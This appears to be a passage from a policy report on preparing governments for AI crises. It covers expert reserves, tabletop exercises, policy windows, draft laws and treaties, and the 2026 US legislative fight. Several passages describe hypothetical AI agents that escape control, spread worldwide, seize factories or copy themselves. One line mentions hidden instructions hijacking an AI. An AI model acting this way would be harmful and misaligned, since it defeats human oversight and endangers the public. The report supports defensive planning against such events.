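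A better arrangement is to use the developer's staff without making them government advisers. They can hand over logs, explain how the model works and carry out orders, while reservists from elsewhere check what they say and a permanent official makes the decisions. Some of these reservists could come from nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, though these employ few people. Others could come from federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, where more of the staff already have security clearances.

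Under American contracting rules, contractors may advise but cannot make decisions reserved for officials, and agencies are supposed to keep enough expertise to evaluate contractors' work and propose alternatives. A reserve of outside experts is therefore most useful to a government that already has good testers of its own.

The arrangement could still fail in a crisis that affected the whole industry. If several companies' models shared a flaw, almost every reservist from industry would have a conflict of interest. Officials should decide beforehand who can waive the rule, and should pair any conflicted expert with someone from outside the industry. Companies might also refuse to release staff they needed for the same emergency, so the government should get their written agreement before relying on those staff.

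### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do. It usually goes like this:

1. The organisers choose what they want to learn and write a scenario to test it.
2. Participants take roles, preferably the jobs they would have in a real crisis.
3. A facilitator gives them the first facts, which are often incomplete, and asks for decisions.
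4. The facilitator adds new events, called "injects", such as a false report or a failed phone network.
5. Notetakers record the decisions and any information, powers or equipment that participants lacked.
6. The group reviews what happened, and the organisers write a report that assigns the repairs to named people.

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find out whether two agencies both think they are in charge, but testing whether a shutdown order would reach the right computers takes a live drill with real equipment.

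### What the AI exercises found

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises imitate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation, so that RAND could repeat the exercise with different groups. Each group had 11 to 14 members. Current or former officials held 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere held the rest. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

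In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so participants in every run wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would be useful in all three cases, such as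 isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vital infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous robots.

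The Hugging Face breach supports the concern about identifying the attacker, since nobody knew for days whose agents were responsible. The exercises are weaker evidence about solutions, because Smith and colleagues recorded what participants wished they had, but nobody tested whether having it would have changed the outcome.

The other two exercises took place within two weeks of each other:

| | RAND | CIGI and Privy Council Office | Institute for Security and Technology |
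|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 8 April 2025 |
| Participants | 11–14 in each run | About 30 | No published number |
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Format | Two-turn crisis meeting | Full-day discussion of five futures | Crisis simulation with injects |
| Main result | Gaps in attribution, shutdown and planning | Recommendations on policy and treaties | No plan that participants could use |

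The Canadian event was more a planning workshop than a crisis exercise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how officials from security and intelligence agencies met AI researchers and company representatives in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted the event with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants considered five versions of 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligent system that nobody can control. The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for all of them, including AGI within five years. A workshop like this helps a government decide what to plan for, but it does not test whether Canada could handle an incident at short notice.

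The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a faster-moving simulation, held alongside a conference in Washington. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments, including China's, and received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of a system. Later updates suggested foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat. The institute's account focuses on the dilemmas the teams faced and omits their decisions, so outsiders can learn little from it about which responses worked.

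All three organisers concluded that governments are unprepared. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since organisations that study AI risk wrote the scenarios and chose whom to invite. The specific gaps are more useful because officials can check them, for example by finding out whether the government has a list of systems to disconnect first.

### Whether practice improves real responses

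The best evidence on exercises comes from medicine, where emergencies are common enough to measure whether practice helps. Staff at a Bristol hospital practised for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Draycott and colleagues (2008) found that 9.3% of babies in such births were injured before the training and 2.3% afterwards. But a randomised trial of a broader training programme in 12 Scottish maternity units found that it did not reduce the share of full-term babies born in poor condition (Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2020). Practising a specific task may work better than general training, or the Bristol hospital may have been unusually good at applying its training.

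Other studies suggest that checklists and reviews afterwards are important parts of an exercise. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) ran 106 simulated emergencies with 17 operating-theatre teams and decided at random when a team could use a written checklist. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined earlier experiments and found that reviews held after a task improved performance by about 25% on average.

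A government could test its AI response plan in the same way. Only half of the teams would get the plan, and observers would count the steps each team missed. RAND intends to move toward this by rerunning its scenario with participants who have ready-made playbooks or a way to identify the attacker quickly.

National disasters are too rare for such trials, so the evidence consists of individual examples. In December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed an outbreak in which a family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. An official who helped lead the drill later told Reuters that it had saved them time in developing tests and finding cases when Covid-19 arrived. The drill deserves only part of the credit, because South Korea had also reformed its outbreak response system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

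Britain got less from a much larger exercise. In October 2016, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with such a pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. They also doubted that social care could support the patients hospitals would need to discharge early.

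By June 2020, officials had implemented only eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. They had been short of staff, partly because of preparations for a no-deal Brexit. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office's emergency unit had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to that work. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 crisis, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test. The exercise had exposed a weakness more than three years earlier, but nobody with enough authority made sure it was fixed.

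Cygnus also did not test early containment. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, so participants never had to ask whether they could have stopped the disease from spreading. In RAND's scenario, the agents are everywhere by the second turn, so participants likewise cannot find out whether acting in the first few hours would have contained them. A government that wants to practise early containment needs a scenario that begins with the first sign of trouble, such as one odd log entry.

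### How to tell a useful exercise from a reassuring one

Some exercises mainly produce reassurance. The organisers give participants the scenario in advance, everyone follows the existing plan, and the final report praises their cooperation. Even when an exercise is run honestly and goes well, it is weak evidence of readiness. Suppose a plan has a flaw that would appear in one crisis out of five. A single exercise has an 80% chance of missing it, and with five exercises using different scenarios, there is still a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all of them miss it. Repeating the same scenario five times might never reveal it.

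An evaluator or funder can ask a few questions:

- Did the organisers set measurable targets beforehand, such as reaching a cloud provider's duty manager within 30 minutes?
- Did the people who would really respond take part, including their deputies?
- Did they use real phone numbers, legal powers and computer access, or simply assume that these would work?
- Did anything go wrong, and does the report describe it plainly?
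- Does each gap have a named owner, a deadline and a budget?
- Did the organisers later repeat the part that failed?

Cygnus would easily pass the fourth question but fail the fifth. Officials can get around a deadline by marking a lesson as complete once they have written a new document, so the answer to the last question is the hardest to fake. An outside body, such as an audit office or a legislative committee, should check the answers a year later.

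A new expert reserve would be worth testing live. Officials could call every reservist without warning on a Saturday night and record how many answer, how many have a conflict, and how long it takes before the first one can read the relevant files. They could also hide a harmless program on a rented server and time how long the team takes to find it and have the provider suspend the account. If the team took four days, the government would know that its plan was too slow for a model that copies itself every 12 hours.

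## Preparing laws and agreements to adopt after a crisis

An exercise can reveal that officials lack a legal power or an agreement with another country. They will rarely get either in time for the emergency, but they may soon afterwards if the crisis opens a policy window, and they can draft the laws and agreements in advance.

### Why ready proposals tend to win

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people conclude from events and statistics that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists propose and revise solutions, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. In the politics stream, elections and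 the public mood change what leaders are willing to do.

A window opens when a new problem or a political change lets advocates join all three streams. It closes when attention moves on, when the people who opened it leave office, or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. There is little time to develop a solution while the window is open, so a proposal that lawyers have already checked and supporters already understand has a large advantage.

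The 2008 financial crisis offers two examples. In April that year, US Treasury officials wrote a plan called "Break the Glass", whose main option was for the government to buy banks' bad mortgage assets. It also listed putting public money directly into the banks. Congress authorised asset purchases in October, and within two weeks the Treasury had switched to putting money into the banks. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer finance agency in a 2007 article, and Congress created one in 2010.

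Britain's Coronavirus Act drew on a pandemic influenza bill that officials had drafted after Exercise Cygnus. Parliament passed it in six days.

These examples are skewed in the theory's favour, because people forget the many drafts that never became law. Speed also matters less after some crises than others. Congress took 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed to pass its main banking reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, so reformers had time to write new provisions and banks had time to lobby against them.

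### Three crises compared

Chatham House, a British think tank, has applied this thinking to AI most fully. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the US and China makes binding international rules on frontier AI nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis may change this. They used published research and expert interviews to compare three earlier crises.

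| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bank failures and frozen credit in all major economies | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | More than 7 million officially recorded deaths |
| Agreement on the cause | High | High, since attackers used a known software flaw | Low, with disputed origins and politicised expertise |
| Institutions in place | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Britain's new cyber agency, but no international body in charge | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers |
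| Reform afterwards | New banking laws, capital rules and the Financial Stability Board | Centralised cyber crisis response in Britain, with little change internationally | Few durable international arrangements |

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks files so attackers can demand payment. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry by buying a domain name.

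Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the scale of reform after the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major powers, people agreed on the cause, capable institutions already existed, and a few of those institutions had enough authority to act quickly. COVID-19 was urgent and global but did not meet these conditions. An AI failure that froze payments in many countries would therefore give reformers a better chance than an AI escaping from one American laboratory, which other governments could treat as an American problem.

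Three cases cannot establish which conditions matter most, especially since the researchers already knew how each one had ended. The Chernobyl accident, which they cite as another success, fits their list of conditions poorly. It had one obvious culprit and harmed some countries far more than others, yet governments adopted two nuclear safety conventions within five months. They negotiated through an existing agency, whose earlier guidelines on accident reporting and assistance gave the drafters a starting point. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence for preparing institutions and texts than for the idea that countries must be harmed equally.

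### What officials can prepare

Some of this work produces documents, and some of it prepares the people who will have to negotiate over them.

| Preparation | What officials settle beforehand | What remains for the crisis | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft statute | Definitions, powers, costs and appeals | Changes to fit the event, and the votes | It addresses a different disaster |
| Dormant treaty | Core duties and how to check compliance | Which optional parts to adopt, and ratification | A major power refuses to join |
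| If-then commitment | The condition, the action and who must act | Deciding whether the condition has occurred | The condition is vague |
| Named negotiators | Who speaks for each government, and their deputies | Bargaining | They change jobs |
| Agreed briefing | Shared terms and basic technical facts | The facts of the event | It encourages premature blame |

A dormant treaty is a text that governments negotiate but do not yet bring into force. Wilkinson and colleagues want these treaties to have a fixed core, optional modules and enforcement through existing bodies. With five independent modules, governments could choose among 32 packages (2⁵), so the drafters would not have to predict the exact crisis. One precedent is the 2016 agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft of it was ready years before governments would accept it. No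 sudden disaster forced the agreement, which suggests that a prepared draft can also succeed through ordinary diplomacy.

International bodies could prepare some measures without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its existing arrangements for crisis coordination to cover financial shocks caused by AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. They want allied governments to investigate incidents together so those governments can agree publicly on the cause.

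If-then commitments began with AI companies, which promised particular safeguards if their models reached particular levels of danger. Governments can make the same kind of promise about their own policy. For example, a government could commit to introducing a prepared licensing bill within ten days if testers in two countries found that a freely downloadable model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Bank regulation already uses similar triggers. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored large banks on their importance to the world economy, and a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

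In November 2025, CNAS proposed an American version, in which the White House science office, the government's AI testing centre and other agencies would plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. That is a sensible fallback, but officials can always decide that the arrangements are still adequate. A firmer trigger would be a specific event, such as a large developer releasing a frontier model after refusing to give testers access to it.

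The think tank also proposes ways to prepare legislators and officials. A national security working group would coordinate agencies and report regularly to Congress on emerging risks and policy options, so members would know the options before they had to vote on them in a hurry. Officials would also write contingency plans for particular AI risk scenarios so that policy could change faster.

Outside groups can make similar plans. An advocacy organisation could choose the two or three crises it considers most likely, write down whom it would call and which text it would send them, and update the list twice a year. The list would also show which relationships and drafts it still lacks. According to a second-hand report, some people in AI policy found this kind of planning very helpful after the Hugging Face breach, but the report concerns how well they responded, not whether any law changed.

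### What happened in Washington in September 2026

The American response to the summer's incidents partly tests these ideas. Alarm peaked in September. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI-related shares then fell worldwide after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development.

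On 10 September, senators from both parties seemed close to introducing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their draft would also have let the government block models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

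The chance to act before November's elections was "essentially shut" by 16 September, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By 29 September, 19 days after the bill had seemed close, the talks had reached a standstill, as *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning. The two leading negotiators, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said the same day that no committee would act before the elections.

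Later that day, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to study the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, lawmakers might eventually turn these steps into law.

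On the Senate floor the same day, the Democrat Mark Warner asked to pass a mandatory alternative. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
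- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill but doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Even without his objection, the bill would have needed approval from the House and probably the president's signature.

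Kingdon's theory explains part of this. The problem had everyone's attention and several proposals existed, but the politics had not changed enough. Trump opposed regulation, and the Republicans who controlled Congress would not push for it against his wishes. The accord may also have helped close the policy window by giving leaders something to cite when asked about legislation. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson, he praised the industry's commitments and promised only further deliberation.

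The drafts were also less ready than they appeared. Warner's bill did not yet have a number. Cruz thought it gave the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for independent judges, and insisted that any federal law deal with conflicting state rules. A complete draft helps only if the people who can block it have already negotiated it, and negotiators could have worked on all of these disputes long before September.

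California is better evidence for the theory. In September, after the political mood had changed, Governor Newsom issued an order that revived parts of a bill he had once vetoed, though those parts have not yet become law.

The summer was also a weak test, because the damage was small and nobody was hurt. But if supporters of the theory explain every failure by saying that the window was never properly open, the theory predicts nothing. They could avoid this by stating beforehand what would count as an open window, such as a party leader scheduling a vote.

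The elections have since changed the politics only partly. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president could still veto those bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, and sees the veto as a reason for modest bills. Advocates of stronger rules could instead prepare two bills, one that Trump might sign now and another for use after a larger shock.

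### Companies are preparing too

AI companies will also have proposals ready, alongside governments and advocates. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

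The planning focuses on educating members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing in October, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first disaster. They expected Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly and to face obstacles, including an economy that depends on AI investment and dangerous models that anyone can already download.

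Some of this is useful, because legislators will need technical help and the companies know how their systems work. But the companies have the money to keep lobbyists, lawyers and friendly experts ready for years, which few public interest groups can afford. Anthropic's draft bill already fits Cruz's stated preference, because a judge would decide whether to block a model. The September accord could likewise become the easiest text to pass in a hurry, because the largest companies have already accepted it.

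A legislature can reduce this advantage by asking its own lawyers and technical advisers to prepare a competing draft. Publishing drafts early also seems to help. After Anthropic's bill leaked, criticism led the company to promise changes.

### How a crisis law can go wrong

Legislators who act in fear may pass powers that they would otherwise reject and later find hard to withdraw. The USA PATRIOT Act is a well-documented example. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, following votes of 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Several provisions came from proposals that had failed in the 1990s. Having drafts ready before a crisis can therefore also help such powers pass, which should concern advocates of AI safety.

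Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006, the government used it to collect the phone records of a large share of Americans, under secret court orders that the public learned of only in 2013. An independent federal oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

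Another section let police search a property and tell the owner later. By 2013 investigators were requesting more than 11,000 such warrants a year, most of them for drug cases and only about 0.5% for terrorism.

Officials could use an AI law for purposes it wasn't meant for in the same way. They might read customers' files under a power meant for finding escaped models in data centres, or use emergency controls on AI to block a political opponent's chatbot. The law could also target the wrong danger. After a cyberattack by someone using a downloaded model, legislators might ban open-weight models and do nothing about the more capable systems that companies run internally. Such a ban could slow criminals, but it would hamper outside safety researchers, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a company's own test.

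Rules written in a hurry can also exclude people they affect. Wilkinson and colleagues found that poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules adopted after 2008, although the crisis had harmed them too. The same could happen with AI if the US, China and a few allies settled the terms of a treaty in a week. Negotiating the core of the treaty before a crisis would give other countries time to take part.

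### Expiry dates and required reviews

The PATRIOT Act set expiry dates for 16 of its provisions, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The section on business records was one of the two that kept an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while its main use was still secret.

In June 2015, two years after the disclosure, the section lapsed for a day. Congress then renewed it in a form that banned bulk collection, and it lapsed again in March 2020. The expiry date eventually helped critics, because the section would lapse if Congress did nothing, but it helped only once legislators and the public knew what the government was doing.

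Regular votes have a similar weakness. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers, but MPs could only keep or reject them as a whole. They kept them every time, and most of them expired only at the act's two-year limit. A vote on each power would have let MPs drop one without losing the others.

Reviews work better when somebody independent can see how officials have used the law. Britain has a reviewer of terrorism legislation who can read secret material and publishes regular reports. An AI emergency law could create a similar post and require a report at least a month before each renewal vote. The report would cover every order made under the law, the evidence for it and any harm it caused. Officials would still control much of the information, so the reviewer would need a legal right to question officials and the companies.

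Expiry dates can also cause useful laws to lapse. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget. If requirements for incident reporting or model testing needed frequent renewal, opponents could end them by waiting until Congress was too distracted to renew them. Short expiry dates therefore suit shutdown powers better than reporting and testing requirements, which can be permanent and still be reviewed regularly.

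### When preparation becomes an excuse to wait

Legislators can use a plan for the next crisis as a reason to do nothing now. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe occurred before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. Schatz wanted mandatory rules immediately, but a less committed senator could adopt the same timetable to avoid the subject. The first large disaster may also do damage that no later law can repair.

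Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governing after a crisis is second-best, but argue that some rules cannot pass today, so preparing them now gives up little progress. This is probably true of a binding treaty between the US and China, but much less true of incident reporting, which California and the EU have already made compulsory, or of giving government testers a right to examine models.

Legislators can prepare a law for use after a crisis by introducing the bill now, holding hearings and letting opponents criticize it. Even if the bill fails, they will learn which clauses lost them votes and can revise the text before the next attempt. Funders who pay for a draft could ask which parts the drafters are trying to pass this year and what is preventing the rest from passing.

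## Benefits and harms when no catastrophe comes

If no AI catastrophe happens in the next 20 years, a draft law written for one may never be used. Testers and response teams could still be useful every week, because governments will have to deal with hacked hospitals, failed software and disease outbreaks anyway. Some of the harms would also come sooner, because officials would be using their new skills and powers all the time instead of once in a generation.

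### What the routes are worth in an ordinary year

The most immediate benefit is defence against ordinary cyberattacks. The head of Britain's cyber agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies think organisations have only months to prepare. Some of those companies sell security products, but preparing is sensible even if their timing is wrong. Testers who know which flaws a new model can exploit can help a hospital decide what to fix first. A response team can use the same duty phones and backup plans against an AI agent or a criminal gang.

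Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Jackson cites this as an example of one firm's error spreading to its customers. Organisations that could work manually for a day coped better. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), George Franco, a retired US Army officer, suggests that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have worsened the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which disrupted fuel supplies to the American East Coast. Franco wants civilian services to keep three backups for essential systems, as the army does.

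Preparations for one disease can help with another. After 2001 the US government paid for a new smallpox vaccine in case terrorists used the virus, and in 2022 health officials gave it to people at risk of mpox, a related disease. Supplies soon ran short, partly because the government had let most of its earlier doses expire.

Government AI expertise could plausibly improve public purchasing and regulation too, but the case for this rests more on argument than on evidence. A department that wants to buy an AI system could ask government testers how often it makes mistakes, or whether a hidden instruction in a document can hijack it. Regulators of banks or medicines could borrow the same testers. However, expertise helps only if somebody can act on it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's automated "Robodebt" scheme demanded unlawful repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients,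 although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that its method had no legal basis. Testers who specialize in anthrax and hacking may also be poor judges of a benefits chatbot, and helping with purchasing would leave them less time to test frontier models.

The value of contingency planning varies the most, because it differs from plan to plan. Contact lists and fallback procedures help in almost any emergency, while a trigger for recalling a frontier model helps in very few.

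### The bank meeting in April

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to understand the risks from Claude Mythos Preview and similar models, and to take precautions. Anthropic had said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it helped compromise a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

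The officials' expertise was mainly in banking. The Federal Reserve's examiners know how banks operate, and regulators had already identified the banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. The officials' knowledge of Mythos came largely from its developer, which had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the release. UK AISI had not yet published its own tests.

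Powell's presence made the warning more credible. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so a warning from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of that dispute. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's involvement as a sign that the concern was about the financial system. By that Friday the Bank of Canada had met with Canadian banks, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting.

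It is unknown whether any of this made banks safer. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the aim was to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), but it is hard to measure how many flaws were fixed because of that awareness. JPMorgan Chase already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important systems before similar models spread. It would probably have looked for flaws without the meeting, which its chief executive could not attend.

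The Federal Reserve did not have access to Mythos for at least three months after the meeting, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), and it was unclear in July whether it had gained access since. It could therefore warn banks about the model but could not use it to search its own systems. The gap was awkward because threats to the country's payment systems had helped trigger Bessent's concern about AI (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). An agreement giving the operators of vital public systems early access to such models would have taken few resources.

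President Trump followed in June with an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models before deployment. It also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and deciding which to fix first. But a lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that banks reporting flaws to a new hub called Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. Banks would report more freely if the law stopped officials from using a report against the bank that sent it, unless the bank had hidden the flaw or refused to fix it.

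### The cryptography disclosure in December

The second case began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately on unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In its guidance, the agency asked them to find and remove several unapproved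 encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Officials could give useful advice without revealing the weaknesses because replacement standards already existed. NIST began looking for post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first in 2024, to prepare for a quantum computer able to break existing encryption, which nobody had yet built. The companies say the new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Preparing for one uncertain danger therefore helped against another, which is better evidence of side benefits than a forecast would be.

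Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, and said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. It is unclear whether the NCSC checked the mathematics itself or relied on the NSA, in which case its confirmation adds less than an independent check would.

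Outsiders cannot tell how urgent the problem is because nobody has named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Both dates could be sensible for different organisations. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects clues from well-informed people, several of whom suspect a weakness in a widely used kind of encryption based on elliptic curves. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information could answer.

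Secrecy also harms defenders. Anthropic had published separate research on the newer standards two days before the NSA's warning, and many people confused the two. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts advised companies to adopt the new algorithms quickly but without panic. Soghoian points out that a rushed change can take important systems offline. Governments can reduce that danger by encouraging systems whose encryption is easy to replace, an approach described in NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*. This would also help with the next discovery.

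### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In a July 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson sets extinction aside and bases the case for resilience on futures where AI causes no catastrophe but frequent accidents, some of them very expensive. The important measure for a country is then its net benefit, which is what it gains from AI minus the damage AI does. A country that develops advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead.

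Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that suffers 5% less damage from AI than the leader. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year but does 98 of damage to the leader and 93.1 to the runner-up. The leader then gains 2 a year and the runner-up 6.9. If the runner-up starts five years after the leader, its total gain passes the leader's about two years after it starts. But if the leader suffers only 20 of damage, it gains 80 a year to the runner-up's 81, and the runner-up needs 400 years to catch up. Resilience is therefore a decisive advantage only if AI's damage nearly cancels its benefits, though in milder futures it is still worth buying as ordinary insurance.

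The argument matters politically because accepting it doesn't require slowing AI down. Many of Jackson's proposals would change how people use AI, for example by limiting how fast an agent can place orders, or by letting a data centre cut off one customer without shutting down the rest. A legislator who thinks the idea of an AI catastrophe is absurd can still vote for them to protect the power grid. Governments may also have to push firms to act, because a company gains little from securing its own systems if a careless supplier can still bring them down.

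There are signs of this wider support. Members of both parties raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee in September (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). Asking questions at a hearing commits them to much less than voting for a budget would, though. Eight technology companies, including fierce competitors, also backed the government's call for faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

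Broad support can also shift a programme's work away from extreme risk. Banks will defend an office that finds flaws in their software, but no industry has an everyday use for a team that practises tracking down escaped AI models. A funder who cares about catastrophe could ask the programme to reserve a fixed share of staff time and exercises for threats that nobody else will pay to address.

### Surveillance and misuse of emergency powers

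The evidence that officials stretch security powers comes from other fields, especially the American counterterrorism laws passed after 2001. Applying it to AI emergency powers is still an argument by analogy, but the analogy is strong because searching data centres for an escaped model would also expose other customers' files.

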